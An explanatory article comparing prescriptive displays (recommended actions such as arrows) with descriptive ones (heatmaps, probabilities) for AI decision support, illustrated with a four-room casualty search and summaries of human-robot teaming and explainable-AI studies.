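# Prescriptive and descriptive displays of AI decisions: what each asks of the human and when each helps

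## What is the difference between a prescriptive and a descriptive display?

In a prescriptive display, an AI system interprets the situation for the person and shows a recommended action or choice, such as a turn arrow in satellite navigation. A descriptive display shows or highlights parts of the situation, such as slow roads coloured red on a traffic map, and leaves the person to interpret them and choose.

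Suppose a robot and a person are searching four rooms for a single casualty. The robot has carried a heat sensor past every door, and it estimates the chance that the casualty is inside as 0.4 for room A, 0.3 for B, 0.2 for C and 0.1 for D. A prescriptive display draws an arrow to room A. A descriptive display instead shades all four rooms on the person's map, from darkest for A to palest for D.

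Both displays come from the same four probabilities, but the arrow doesn't show how far apart they are. It would look the same if the chances were 0.97 for A and 0.01 for each of the others, which would be a very different search. The arrow also adds a judgement about what is worth doing. If every room takes equally long to search, it is best to go in order of probability, which means searching two rooms on average, compared with three in the reverse order. But suppose room A has a jammed door and takes ten minutes, while B takes two. Searching A then gives a 0.04 chance per minute of finding the casualty and searching B gives 0.15, so a sensible planner would point the arrow at B, while the shading would stay the same because the probabilities haven't changed.

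### How researchers word the distinction

*Descriptive and Prescriptive Visual Guidance to Improve Shared Situational Awareness* (Tabrez, Luebbers and Hayes, 2022), a paper on human-robot teaming, defines prescriptive guidance as "visualizing recommended actions" and descriptive guidance as "visualizing state space information to aid in decision-making". The state space is the set of conditions the environment could be in. In the four-room search, these conditions differ in which room holds the casualty. The paper's example is also a search for a victim, with probabilities that change as the human and the robot search more of the area.

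In a game that tested the idea, a person wearing an augmented-reality headset looked for hidden mines with a simulated drone. The headset could show a probability map as a heatmap over the floor, or a planning step could turn the same map into arrows showing the person's next moves. A designer can therefore build either kind of display from one model, or show both at once.

Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey (2022), in *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration*, instead distinguish the two by how they affect the person's choice. They say a descriptive explanation informs the person's own decision, while a prescriptive one guides the person "toward a pre-determined choice". Their participants defended cities from missiles in a video game, with help from an aiming agent and from extra symbols on the screen.

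Daronnat's doctoral thesis, *Factors influencing Trust, Reliance, Performance and Cognitive Workload in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2021), covers the same six sets of symbols but words the distinction a third way. In the thesis, descriptive visualisations highlight important elements and let users make sense of them, while prescriptive ones process more of the information for the user. Daronnat also uses "prescriptive" to mean telling users what to do, without distinguishing the two meanings.

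### Processing the data and naming an action

How much a system has processed its data is separate from whether the result names an action. To produce the shaded map, the robot needs a model of its sensor's errors, a starting estimate for each room and a rule for updating the estimates. That is nearly all the computation the arrow needs, but the map names no action. A simpler arrow that always points to the nearest unsearched room names an action after hardly any processing.

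Plainly descriptive displays also vary a good deal in how heavily their information is processed. In *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Explainable Decision Support for Human-Robot Teams*, Tabrez, Luebbers and colleagues (2024) worried that a heatmap of a very large area would overwhelm people. They divided a map of about 10,000 squares into 100 regions and proposed colouring each region by the number of targets the system expects to find there. The regional map summarises more than the square-by-square one, but both are descriptive because neither marks a route.

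The missile game shows what happens when the two questions run together. Daronnat sorted the six sets of symbols as follows:

- Threat Shapes put a red triangle on each missile that the agent recognised as a threat and a green polygon on the harmless ones. Label: prescriptive.
- Priority Numbers marked missiles with their place in the agent's order of priority. Label: descriptive.
- Agent's Prioritisation drew red squares on the threats, larger and more opaque for the more important ones. Label: prescriptive.
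- Missile Paths drew each missile's trajectory. Label: descriptive.
- Agent's Plan drew a line between targets in the order in which the agent aimed at them. Label: prescriptive.
- Performance Graph showed how well the team was doing and whether it was getting better or worse. Label: descriptive.

The labels for the trajectories and the planned line are unsurprising, but those for Priority Numbers and Agent's Prioritisation are odd. Both displays show an order in which to deal with missiles, one in digits and the other in the size of a square, yet Priority Numbers is labelled descriptive and Agent's Prioritisation prescriptive. Daronnat writes that the numbers show which missiles the user is "advised to focus on", which sounds like a recommendation. Threat Shapes is labelled prescriptive because it does most of the processing, although a red triangle only classifies a missile. Classifying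 does come close to advising in this game, where the only thing to do with a threat is shoot it. The labels affect how one reads the results, since Priority Numbers was among the displays that helped most and was counted as descriptive.

Whether a display names an action seems the better test of whether it is prescriptive or descriptive. An observer can apply this test by looking at the screen, without knowing what the software did beforehand, and the result reflects who makes the choice. The amount of processing is a matter of degree and needs to be stated separately for each display.

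### Where common displays fall

| Display | In the four-room search | Processing | Names an action? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera feed | Live picture from each doorway | Little | No |
| Simple arrow | Arrow to the nearest unsearched room | Little | Yes |
| Shaded map | All four rooms shaded by probability | Heavy | No |
| Risk score | "0.4" on the door of room A | Heavy | No, unless a cut-off comes with it |
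| Ranked options | A list: A, B, C, D | Heavy | Depends on what the ranks mean |
| Warning flag | Red flag on every room above 0.25 | Heavy | Not in words, but often in effect |
| Saliency map | Overlay on the heat image of room A | Heavy | No |
| Computed arrow | Arrow to the best room to search next | Heavy | Yes |

Several of these displays can switch between descriptive and prescriptive with little change to the screen. For example, a display that shows a doctor that a patient has a 12% risk of a stroke is descriptive. If "treat above 10%" is printed next to the number, the display becomes prescriptive, because the doctor only has to compare the two numbers to get a recommendation.

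A ranked list is ambiguous in a similar way. It might rank rooms by likelihood or by where to go next, and the two orders can be the same until the most likely room has a jammed door. A person who reads a list of likelihoods as a list of instructions will then waste ten minutes on the wrong room, so it is important to use a heading that makes clear which ranking the list shows.

A warning flag reduces a probability to yes or no. A cut-off of 0.25 puts flags on rooms A and B, and lowering it to 0.15 adds room C. Someone has to choose the cut-off, and choosing it sensibly means weighing a missed casualty against time spent in an empty room. The arrow involves the same kind of judgement, but it is harder to see in a flag. If people have been trained to respond to a flag in only one way, it works as an instruction, whatever its designer intended.

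A saliency map is an overlay that marks the parts of an input that most influenced a model's output. Like the shaded map, it names no action, but it describes the model's calculation and only indirectly the building. A bright patch on the heat image of room A shows which pixels raised the robot's estimate, and those pixels could be a person or a radiator. A saliency map usually accompanies another output, and whether the screen as a whole is prescriptive depends on that output. The screen is descriptive if the overlay accompanies "Person, 0.4" and prescriptive if it accompanies "Enter room A".

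### Older terms and neighbouring ones

Before the current names were in use, aviation researchers made the same distinction between status displays, which show a system's state, and command displays, which show what to do about it. A status display might show that an aircraft is 200 feet below its assigned altitude, while a command display would show an instruction to climb.

*Compatibility and Consistency in Display-Control Systems* (1992) reports an experiment comparing status (descriptive) and command (prescriptive) formats. Subjects performed a flight control task while responding to between one and four analogue indicators. When they had to report an indicator's state aloud, the status format had the advantage. When they had to correct the state by hand, neither format had an advantage, although commands might have been expected to help because the subjects only had to act. The experiment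 used a single laboratory task, but it is an early hint that the better format depends on what the person has to do with the information.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed a more general scheme in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They divided the work a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. In the four-room search, the robot acquires information when it reads its heat sensor, analyses it when it works out the four probabilities, and selects an action when it chooses room A. If it then drove to room A and searched it alone, it would also implement the action, and the person would no longer choose anything.

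Descriptive displays present the results of acquisition and analysis, while prescriptive displays present the result of selection and leave implementation to the person. Each stage can range from fully manual to fully automatic, so the scheme separates processing information from naming an action. The shaded map combines highly automated analysis with manual selection. Conversely, a physician can reach a diagnosis without a machine, then enter it into software that recommends a treatment.

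*Characterizing Guidance in Visual Analytics* (Ceneda, Gschwandtner and colleagues, 2017) describes three degrees of guidance for people exploring complex data with interactive charts: orienting, directing and prescribing. It defines guidance as a process that gradually narrows the gap keeping someone from continuing an analysis effectively. In the search example, shading the rooms would orient the person, a shortlist of A and B would direct them, and the arrow would prescribe. Ranked options, which fit awkwardly into a two-way split between prescriptive and descriptive displays, count as directing.

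Ceneda and colleagues also distinguish between a person who doesn't know the target and one who knows the target but not the path to it. Arrows can help in either case. If the person has already decided on room B and asks for the way there, an arrow along the corridor prescribes the route but not the choice of room.

Business analytics uses "descriptive" and "prescriptive" differently. Descriptive analytics summarises what has happened, predictive analytics estimates what will happen, and prescriptive analytics suggests what to do about it. These terms classify analyses by the question the analyst wants answered, whereas a descriptive display can show the output of any analysis that does not recommend an action. For example, a map of where burglaries are likely next week is a descriptive display of predictive analytics.

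### Situation awareness, reliance and automation bias

Situation awareness is one of three concepts that recur in experiments on the two kinds of display. It is knowing what is around you, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Suppose the person searches room A and finds it empty. The chances for B, C and D then rise to 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17. Someone using the shaded map can anticipate this change and plan for it, while someone who has seen only the arrow has to wait for the next one.

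Reliance means acting on what the AI shows. It is appropriate when the AI is right, and it is over-reliance when the AI is wrong. Luebbers, Tabrez and Hayes (2022) use different terms in *Augmented Reality-Based Explainable AI Strategies for Establishing Appropriate Reliance and Trust*. They call accepting good advice "appropriate compliance" and reserve "appropriate reliance" for rejecting bad advice. Reliance is easier to measure with a prescriptive display, such as an arrow, than with a descriptive one, such as a heatmap, because a heatmap gives no instruction to follow or ignore. Tabrez and colleagues measured how often people followed the AI's arrows, but they could calculate that rate only for the rounds that had arrows.

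When the situation is uncertain, the right recommendation can still turn out badly. Even if the robot's probabilities are perfect, the arrow to room A leads to an empty room six times out of ten, though room A is still the best first choice if the rooms take equally long to search. After one empty room, a person who sees only the arrow can't tell whether the advice was bad or just unlucky, and could reasonably start to distrust a robot that is working as well as it can. A person who also sees the 0.4 probability for room A would not be surprised to find it empty.

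Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid without checking other evidence enough. In the four-room search, a person shows this bias if they hear knocking from room C but still follow the arrow to room A. A descriptive display doesn't necessarily prevent this, since the same person could see the dark shading on room A and go there just as quickly despite the knocking.

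## What work does each display leave to the person?

With a prescriptive display, the person only has to decide whether to follow the advice. That is less work than interpreting and choosing for themselves, but the advice can be hard to judge well when the display shows nothing else.

### From seeing a display to acting

Between seeing a display and acting on it, a person has up to five things to do. In the four-room search they look like this:

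| Step | With the shaded map | With the arrow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | See the four rooms and their shading | See the arrow |
| Interpret | Read darker as likelier, and judge how much likelier | Work out which door the arrow points to |
| Combine with own knowledge | Adjust for anything the robot doesn't know, such as a jammed door | Ask whether anything they know counts against room A |
| Choose | Weigh likelihood against search time and pick a room | Follow the arrow or refuse |
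| Check | Compare the shading with other evidence, such as knocking | Compare the arrow with the same evidence |

The arrow does nearly all of the interpreting and choosing for the person. With either display, the person still has to do the combining, because it depends on information they have and the robot lacks. The arrow also leaves the checking to the person, but removes much of the information they would use to do it. Parasuraman and colleagues' four stages of automation don't list combining or checking separately, so it is easy to forget that someone still has to do them.

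Suppose a colleague has already searched room A and told the person by radio that it is empty, but the robot hasn't received the message. With the shaded map, the person crosses off room A and divides each of the other chances by their total, 0.6. The results are 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17, just as if they had searched room A themselves, so they search room B next.

With the arrow alone, the person can obey and search an empty room, or refuse. If they refuse, they have three rooms left and no information to tell them apart. If they then pick at random, they have a one in three chance of finding the casualty in the next room they search, compared with one in two for the map reader. On average, they will search two rooms and the map reader will search 1.67.

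The map reader can skip the division. Room B was one and a half times as likely as room C before the radio message and still is afterwards, so the shading still gives the order of search if the rooms take equally long. The new probabilities matter when the reader has to compare a room with something that isn't on the map, such as when deciding whether a 50% chance in room B justifies calling a team away from another building.

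Better software could improve either display. If the person could mark room A as empty, the map could rescale its shading and the arrow could point to B. Part of the problem with the arrow in this example is that the person can't tell the robot what they know. But many decision aids do work like the bare arrow. According to *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (2026), in the dominant design a model makes a prediction and a recommendation, which the user accepts or rejects. The paper adds that users in applied settings often value AI for organising evidence and reducing tedious work, and would rather interpret the evidence themselves.

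### Sense-making

A descriptive display leaves the person with work that researchers call sense-making: gathering information, fitting it into an account of the situation, and revising that account. Russell, Stefik and colleagues (1993), in *The Cost Structure of Sensemaking*, describe it as searching for a representation (a way of organising the data) and then encoding the data in it to answer task-specific questions. Both steps take time and mental effort, and people switch representations to reduce that effort. The shaded map is a representation that takes little effort to use. A printout of the robot's heat readings would hold much the same information, but comparing the rooms from it would take far longer.

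Some data won't fit the representation a person has chosen. According to Stony Brook University lecture slides that summarise the 1993 paper, these data are the "residue", which people use to find a better representation. For someone who thinks the casualty is in room A, knocking from room C is residue.

Pirolli and Card (2005) built on this work in a study of intelligence analysts and divided sense-making into two large loops, which the website Visual Thinking Design Patterns summarises. In the foraging loop, the analyst searches for information, filters it, reads it and extracts what matters. In the sense-making loop, the analyst builds a mental model that accounts for the evidence and applies it to the problem. The analyst repeats each loop because a new hypothesis suggests new things to look for.

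In the four-room search, the robot forages by carrying its sensor past the doors and filtering the readings. The shaded map shows the results to the person, who starts the second loop with a hypothesis, such as that the casualty is in room A. They can test it by shouting and listening. If they hear knocking from room C, they can revise the hypothesis or look for another explanation, such as a loose pipe. The robot goes through both loops before it shows the arrow. The person can still build and test their own hypotheses, but they have to start from what they can see and hear themselves.

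Some projects deliberately divide the work between the loops. *Incorporating the Sensemaking Loop from Intelligence Analysis*, an essay on digital history, describes projects in which automation produced the evidence and scholars interpreted it.

People left to do the second loop may not go through it carefully. Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022), in *Sensible AI*, draw on the organisational theorist Karl Weick, who held that people look for an account plausible enough to let them carry on, and often stop there even if it isn't accurate. They infer that people given a plausible explanation of an AI's prediction will not search for the correct one, and that explanations do harm if they arrive before people have time to reflect. *Who's Sense is This?* (2026) raises a related worry, that current AI tends to settle vague questions early and to introduce hypotheses that no human proposed. Its evidence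 comes from people working with other people, who risked fixating on an insight if they saw it too soon.

Both papers argue from theory or by analogy, and neither tests the two kinds of display. The concern they raise applies most obviously to the arrow. But a dark patch on room A also suggests a hypothesis before the person has looked at anything, and the person may not investigate further.

### How well people handle the probabilities

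Even a careful person may revise probabilities badly. In *A Functional Model of Sensemaking in a Neurocognitive Architecture*, Lebiere, Pirolli and colleagues (2013) compared a computer model of sense-making with 45 employees of MITRE, an American research organisation. The participants saw events on a map and estimated the probability that each of several groups was responsible for a new event, without pen, paper or calculator. The researchers scored the certainty of each set of estimates from 0 (all groups equally likely) to 1 (one group certain).

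In one task with four groups, the ideal calculation gave a certainty of 0.79, while participants with the same evidence averaged 0.11 because they spread their probabilities far too evenly. The gap was much smaller, 0.31 against 0.41, in a task where the events lay along roads. When a later task added coloured regions as a clue, people tended to make the opposite error, leaning too far towards the most likely group.

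Ruling out an empty room is much easier than these tasks, and the robot has already turned its readings into probabilities. The results are more worrying for a descriptive display that shows several layers of evidence and leaves the person to combine them.

People also lose points when they choose for themselves. In some of the tasks, participants divided 100 units of resources among the four groups, and their score was the number of units they had put on the correct group. The paper illustrates the scoring with a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10, which happens to match the chances in the four-room search. If those were the true chances, that split would score 30 on average (0.4 × 40 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 10), while putting everything on the most likely group would score 40. Participants varied widely, but on average they came closer to the proportional split than to putting everything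 on one group. An arrow pointing to the most likely group would have prevented that loss.

### A small model of the trade-off

Whether the arrow or the map leads to fewer mistakes depends partly on how often the AI is right. The model below uses invented numbers to compare the two.

Let p be the probability that the AI is right, meaning that the action it favours is the best one given everything the robot and the person know between them. (A room can be the right choice and still turn out to be empty.)

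- With the arrow, the person catches 20% of the AI's errors, thanks to knowledge such as the radio message, and never rejects good advice. The error rate is 0.8(1 − p).
- With the map, the person decides correctly 95% of the time when the AI is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. The error rate is 0.05p + 0.4(1 − p).

| How often the AI is right | Errors with the arrow | Errors with the map |
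| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 24.0% | 15.5% |
| 80% | 16.0% | 12.0% |
| 89% | 8.8% | 8.9% |
| 95% | 4.0% | 6.8% |
| 99% | 0.8% | 5.4% |

The two rates are equal at p = 8/9, or about 0.89. Switching from the arrow to the map prevents 40 mistakes in every 100 cases where the AI is wrong and causes 5 in every 100 where it is right, so the effects cancel out when the AI is right eight times for each time it is wrong. The map does better if the AI is right less often than that, and the arrow does better if it is right more often.

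The crossing depends heavily on these assumptions. If map readers make mistakes in 10% of the cases where the AI is right, instead of 5%, the balance falls to four to one and the crossing to 0.8. The assumption that nobody rejects a good arrow is also generous. If people reject 3% of good arrows and the map error rate stays at 5%, the map causes only 2 extra mistakes per 100 cases where the AI is right, and the crossing rises to about 0.95.

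Reading a map also takes longer than following an arrow. Suppose it takes 30 seconds longer and a wrong decision wastes ten minutes. The extra reading then adds as much delay, on average, as a 5-point rise in the error rate, and the crossing drops from 0.89 to 0.78. If a wrong decision wastes 100 minutes, the same 30 seconds barely matter and the crossing is about 0.88. If a wrong decision wastes ten minutes and the map takes four minutes longer to read, the arrow is at least as good as the map however often the AI is wrong.

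The model treats the 20% and 60% catch rates as fixed, but people probably check an arrow less carefully after following many correct ones, so the arrow may do worse with a very reliable AI than the table suggests. The model treats all mistakes as equally serious, although abandoning a casualty is much worse than searching an empty room. It leaves out what people learn with experience, and designs that show an arrow in clear cases and a map in doubtful ones. It also uses the same success rates for every map, though some maps are much harder to read than others.

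### Reading an opponent's gaze

Experiments with a board game show how large those differences can be. In Ticket to Ride, players claim railway routes between cities on a map and keep their goals hidden, so it helps to guess where an opponent plans to build. In *Evaluating Real-Time Gaze Representations to Infer Intentions in Competitive Turn-Based Strategy Games* (2017), Newn, Velloso and colleagues recorded where players looked on the screen and overlaid their gaze on the game in nine ways. Each of 27 spectators watched 27 clips of up to a minute. After each clip, they circled the area they thought interested the player and highlighted the routes they thought the player was planning.

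The nine visualisations included a heatmap, which coloured the places the player had looked at over the last two seconds, and a cursor, which was a large ring around the current gaze point. The spotlight was a red circle that faded towards its edges, and the convex hull was a polygon that stretched and shrank to enclose recent gaze points. In the table, precision is the share of the spectators' markings that was correct, and recall is the share of the correct answer that they marked.

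| Visualisation | Area: precision / recall | Routes: precision / recall | How informative it seemed (1–7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heatmap | 0.62 / 0.72 | 0.57 / 0.41 | 4.9 |
| Cursor | 0.53 / 0.56 | 0.59 / 0.47 | 4.8 |
| Spotlight | 0.26 / 0.48 | 0.41 / 0.20 | 5.0 |
| Convex hull | 0.27 / 0.50 | 0.20 / 0.08 | 3.3 |

Spectators found five times as large a share of the routes with the heatmap as with the convex hull, although both summarise about two seconds of gaze. They couldn't always tell which displays they were reading well. They rated the spotlight the most informative of the nine, although their precision for areas was lowest with it. Each visualisation appeared in only three clips, so some of these differences may come from the clips.

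Newn and colleagues conclude that people have a "remarkable ability" to infer intent from gaze. That seems overstated for the routes, since spectators missed more than half of them even with the best display, and even though they had no game of their own to play. Gaze is also hard to interpret because eyes jump about constantly and a tracker can't distinguish close study from absent-minded looking.

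People who were playing the game had further difficulties. In the lab study *Looks can be deceiving* (Newn, Allison and colleagues, 2018), players worked out an opponent's plans better when they could see the opponent's gaze. But players who knew that their eyes were being tracked used misleading eye movements to hide their plans, so anyone reading the display also had to judge whether the gaze was deceptive. The group later reported that seeing an opponent's gaze had not improved players' performance, because players neglected their own strategy while working out the opponent's.

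In a 2019 experiment, the Melbourne researchers used an AI agent to interpret the opponent's gaze. The agent predicted the opponent's route from their gaze and moves, and a team member put the predictions into words by following fixed rules. On recordings of earlier games, the agent had scored 0.57 for recognising plans, on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 0.37 for a person reading the gaze. Thirty players then each played three rounds: one with a live heatmap of the opponent's gaze, one with a short written prediction every minute, and one with a longer prediction and an explanation every two minutes.

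The written predictions are still descriptive, because they give the opponent's likely route and leave the player to decide how to respond. But such predictions can easily become advice. When the researchers asked 20 other people to write them for a teammate, some wrote recommendations, including one to block the route from Helena to Duluth.

The agent did not improve the players' performance, and their ratings of the three kinds of help did not differ significantly. Ten of the 30 players called the live gaze distracting. Ten players said they had to spend time deciphering the predictions, mostly because they didn't know where the cities were. The agent had spared them the work of interpreting eye movements, but they had to read a sentence and find its place names on a map. One player suggested highlighting the route on the board instead, which would have kept the agent's interpretation without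 making players search for the cities.

### Charts that experts misread

Charts that explain an AI model's output leave a different kind of interpretation to the person. SHAP, a widely used method, divides a prediction among the features that produced it. If a model puts the average risk of default on a loan at 50% and one applicant's risk at 75%, SHAP splits the 25-point difference among facts about the applicant, such as their credit history. *Making SHAP Rap* (Chromik, 2021) points out that SHAP presents the result as a chart and leaves all the interpretation to the user, and that even machine-learning experts misread these charts.

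*Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) observed 11 data scientists using SHAP and another explanation tool and surveyed 197 more. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, and many trusted the tools too much. A loan officer has an even harder job, because they have to work out what a bar on the chart shows about the model and then what that implies for the loan.

Chromik's remedy was SHAPRap, an interface that colours each fact about an applicant by its effect on the predicted risk and explains the colours in short texts. Sixteen people explored it for 10 to 15 minutes and then tried to predict the AI's output for six loan requests. Six did worse than random guessing. Eleven thought they understood at least which features mattered most, but only six of those eleven beat random guessing, which shows that people can feel they understand an explanation when they don't. No group used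 the charts without the texts, so the study can't show whether the texts helped.

*Enhancing XAI Interpretation through a Reverse Mapping from Insights to Visualizations* (Nuthalapati, Hinds and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to catch such misunderstandings. Users write down what they think a chart shows, and a language model turns the text into a precise statement and prompts the user for anything missing. The system then highlights the relevant parts of the chart or draws another chart that suits the statement better.

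In one example, a user looks at a scatter plot from a model that predicts the progression of diabetes and writes that blood pressure contributes to increased progression "in most patients". The system restates this as the claim that blood pressure raises more patients' predictions than it lowers. It then draws the two groups side by side, and the group with lowered predictions is visibly larger. The user still has to interpret the plot, but the system helps check that interpretation.

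In a preliminary study with 25 people, 84% called the added visuals very helpful. Participants who had started with a wrong statement and missed the error on the original chart spotted it 56% of the time after seeing the new visuals. The study had no comparison group, so some of them might have found the mistake just by looking again. Three more people tried the system under supervision, and all said it made them think more carefully. They also said that using it well takes a basic understanding of charts and AI explanations, which the people most likely to misread a chart may not have.

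## What did experiments that compared the two directly find?

In an augmented-reality search game, 19 players moved faster with prescriptive arrows than with a descriptive heatmap, but they trusted the arrows least, and most wanted both together. In an online missile game with 180 players, the displays that the researchers counted as descriptive did slightly better, but this depends on which displays count as descriptive. The gaze and SHAP studies tested descriptive displays without a prescriptive one.

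### One map, two displays

Tabrez and colleagues built the search game around a planning algorithm called MARS (Min-entropy Algorithm for Robot-supplied Suggestions). It is for teams in which robots explore and take sensor readings, but only a person can do the final job, such as carrying out a casualty. The whole team shares one map of the probability that each location holds a target. The algorithm runs in a loop:

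1. It starts with an estimate for each location, which is the same everywhere if nobody has any information.
2. It works out the best moves for the robots, and the robots make them.
3. The robots take sensor readings, and the algorithm updates the map using Bayes' rule.
4. It uses the new map to work out the best moves for the person.
5. The headset shows the map as a heatmap, the moves as arrows, or both.
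6. The person acts, and what they find updates the map again.

Steps 2 and 4 each solve a Markov decision process, which describes a problem by its states, the actions available, the chance of each result and the reward for each move. The solution gives the action with the highest expected total reward in each state. The robots and the person have separate processes because they need different rewards.

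If a location has probability p of holding a target, a robot's reward for visiting it depends on 0.5 − |0.5 − p|, which is largest when p is 0.5. The robot also earns a bonus for keeping its distance from teammates, so that the team spreads out. The person's reward for going to the location depends on p, minus a penalty for time. If room A had a 0.9 chance of holding the casualty, the probability terms would be 0.9 for the person and 0.1 for a robot, so the person should go to room A while the robot checks a location where p is closer to 0.5.

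"Min-entropy" refers to reducing uncertainty, which entropy measures in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. The four rooms, with chances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, have 1.85 bits. If the person searches room A and finds it empty, the uncertainty falls to 1.46 bits. Finding the casualty there would reduce it to zero. Averaged over both outcomes, searching A removes 0.97 bits, compared with 0.88 for B, 0.72 for C and 0.47 for D. MARS uses a simpler formula instead of these averages. It gives 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which ranks the rooms in the same order.

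Searching reduces uncertainty on average, but a single search can increase it. Suppose the chances were 0.97 for room A and 0.01 for each of the other three rooms. Finding room A empty would raise the uncertainty from 0.24 to 1.58 bits, because the other three rooms would then be equally likely.

### The mine search

In the game, a headset projected a grid of 45 cardboard boxes onto the floor, and four of the boxes hid mines. On each turn, the player either walked one square or opened the box where they stood, which defused any mine inside. Leaving a mined box unopened set off the mine, which didn't end the round but, as players knew, lowered their score. A virtual drone flew over three squares per turn with a sensor that gave false alarms on 10% of empty squares and missed 1% of mines.

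If every square starts with the same chance of hiding a mine (4 in 45, or about 9%), one alarm from that sensor raises the chance to only 49%, because the many empty squares can cause false alarms. A second alarm on the same square would raise it to about 91%, while an all-clear would cut it to about 1%. The drone scanned some squares more than once, so the best plan could change abruptly. The arrow sometimes sent players between two suspect squares back the way they had come, which Tabrez and colleagues call a "switchback".

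The planner could also recommend opening a box that was probably empty. Let p be the chance of a mine in the current square, q the chance in the next one, β the weight on dealing with mines and c the cost of a turn. The expected immediate reward is βp − c for opening the box and q − βp − c for moving on, since moving on may set off a mine. Opening is better if 2βp is greater than q. With β set to 1 for illustration, opening is better when the chance of a mine is 30% in the current square and 50% in the next. The full planner also considers later moves.

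Each participant played one round with arrows and a pin marking the box to open, one with a heatmap, and one with both. The order of the first two varied, but everyone played the combined round last. The mines were in different places in each round.

| Measure | Arrows | Heatmap | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average time for the round | 253 s | 297 s | 237 s |
| Average time per move | 8.6 s | 10.4 s | 8.7 s |
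| Moves that matched the advice | 83% | Not applicable | 78% |
| Final ranking for trust (3 is best) | 1.32 | 2.16 | 2.52 |
| Final ranking for help with decisions (3 is best) | 1.37 | 2.11 | 2.53 |
| Mental load, as a rank (3 is heaviest) | 2.63 | 2.24 | 2.32 |

Players took 1.8 seconds longer per move with the heatmap than with the arrows, a statistically significant difference. Over a round of about 28 moves, this adds up to about 50 seconds, enough to explain the whole gap in total time. The heatmap seems to have slowed people's decisions without lengthening their routes. The gap in total time was not significant by itself, but the analysis treated the rounds as if different people had played them, which probably made real differences harder to detect.

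Players completed the round significantly faster with the combined display than with the heatmap. Their time per move was close to that with the arrows, so they must have finished sooner than with the arrows because they needed fewer moves, roughly 27 against 29. Seeing both displays could have helped, or players could have improved with practice, since they had already completed two rounds. The reported measures leave out how many mines players set off, and there was no scored round without guidance, so the experiment provides little evidence about errors or about how much either display helped compared with no guidance.

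Players tended to rate the arrows as imposing the heaviest load, although Tabrez and colleagues had expected the heatmap to be the most demanding display. The differences between pairs of displays were just short of statistical significance. The load scale had only two items, stress and cumbersomeness, so it probably measured irritation at switchbacks better than mental effort. One player said that the heatmap "required more thought" but gave them more confidence.

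Players ranked both the heatmap and the combined display significantly above the arrows for trust. One complained that with arrows alone "you couldn't see why the system was changing its mind". When asked which display they would choose for a fourth round, 11 of the 19 players picked the combined display.

It is less clear whether seeing the heatmap helped people depart from the arrows wisely. Excluding decisions to open boxes, players stayed on the recommended path 90% of the time with arrows alone and 83% with both displays, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. With arrows alone, players who followed more of the advice tended to need fewer moves (a correlation of −0.49). With both displays, the correlation was only −0.11. Tabrez and colleagues suggest that departing from the path is less harmful when people have information to guide them.

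That is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. There were too few players to show reliably that the two correlations differ, and a rough test gives a p-value of about 0.24. The measures are also linked by construction, because opening an unnecessary box both goes against the advice and uses up a move.

The paper recommends combining the displays where possible, so that people can save effort by following the arrows and still see enough to overrule them. It warns that a heatmap works less well for large, complicated areas and urgent tasks, because the person has to plan ahead. This warning is based on the design of the displays rather than on test results, since the experiment used one small grid and had no time limit. Players also asked for an alert when the drone found a likely mine outside their field of view, and for an explanation when the path changed.

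### When should a robot explain its advice?

Luebbers and colleagues took up that last request in their 2022 follow-up. They proposed adding a small penalty to the planner for paths that differ a lot from the previous one, which would prevent switchbacks that gain very little. When a change was worth making, the robot would explain it, but it would not explain everything, because people pay less attention to explanations that come too often.

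In *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues turned this into a rule. The robot estimates what the person expects, using the last recommendation they received, and compares it with the new recommendation in two ways:

- How far apart are the expected rewards? This catches cases where the stakes have changed.
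- How different are the paths? Each square that is on one path but not the other adds to the score, and nearby squares add more. If the score shrinks by a factor of 0.8 with each step of distance, for example, a changed square one step away adds 0.8 and one five steps away adds 0.33.

The robot weights these scores, separately and in combination, and takes the largest result as the value of explaining. It explains only if that value exceeds the penalty for interrupting the person. A designer has to set the weights and the penalty for each task, so the rule still depends on a judgement about how much interruptions matter.

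Luebbers's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Spatially-Grounded Communication for Mental Model Alignment in Human-Robot Teams*, reports two studies of this work. In the first, ten graduate students in robotics and human-computer interaction watched recordings of a treasure hunt and rated from 1 to 5 how useful an explanation would be at various moments. Explanations on every turn averaged 2.34, those on every fourth turn 2.74, and those that followed the rule 4.16. The rule and the every-fourth-turn schedule both gave five explanations in 21 turns, so the difference in their ratings suggests that the timing mattered and not just the number. But the raters were only watching, so they did not have to stop playing to read anything.

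The second study looked at what the explanations should contain. It used data from 91 people recruited online, who hunted for treasure in a maze while drones recommended a path. Everyone saw the recommended path, which was a prescriptive display. When the path changed enough to trigger the rule, some players also saw how the chances of finding treasure had changed, and others saw the expected results of the new and old paths. A control group saw no explanation.

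In the four-room search, suppose a new reading cuts the chance that the casualty is in room A from 0.4 to 0.1 and raises the chance for room B from 0.3 to 0.45. An explanation of the first kind would add descriptive information to the recommendation by showing those numbers. One of the second kind would add a reason to obey it, for example that finding the casualty should take four minutes by going to B but nine by going to A.

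| Measure | Expected results | Changed chances | No explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moves that matched the advice | 83% | 73% | 71% |
| Treasures found | 8.9 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| Time per move | 1.35 s | 2.06 s | 1.90 s |
| Trust in the system (1–7) | 4.05 | 5.03 | 4.87 |

Players who saw the expected results followed more advice, found more treasure and moved faster than players who saw the chances or no explanation. But they trusted the system significantly less than players who saw the chances. Reported workload didn't differ significantly. Showing the chances, the descriptive display, didn't significantly improve compliance, treasure or trust compared with giving no explanation.

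In the thesis, Luebbers recommends giving the expected results when the robot is much more competent than the person or when the person must decide quickly. When the robot is less reliable or the person is an expert, Luebbers recommends showing the probabilities, because this encourages people to think for themselves.

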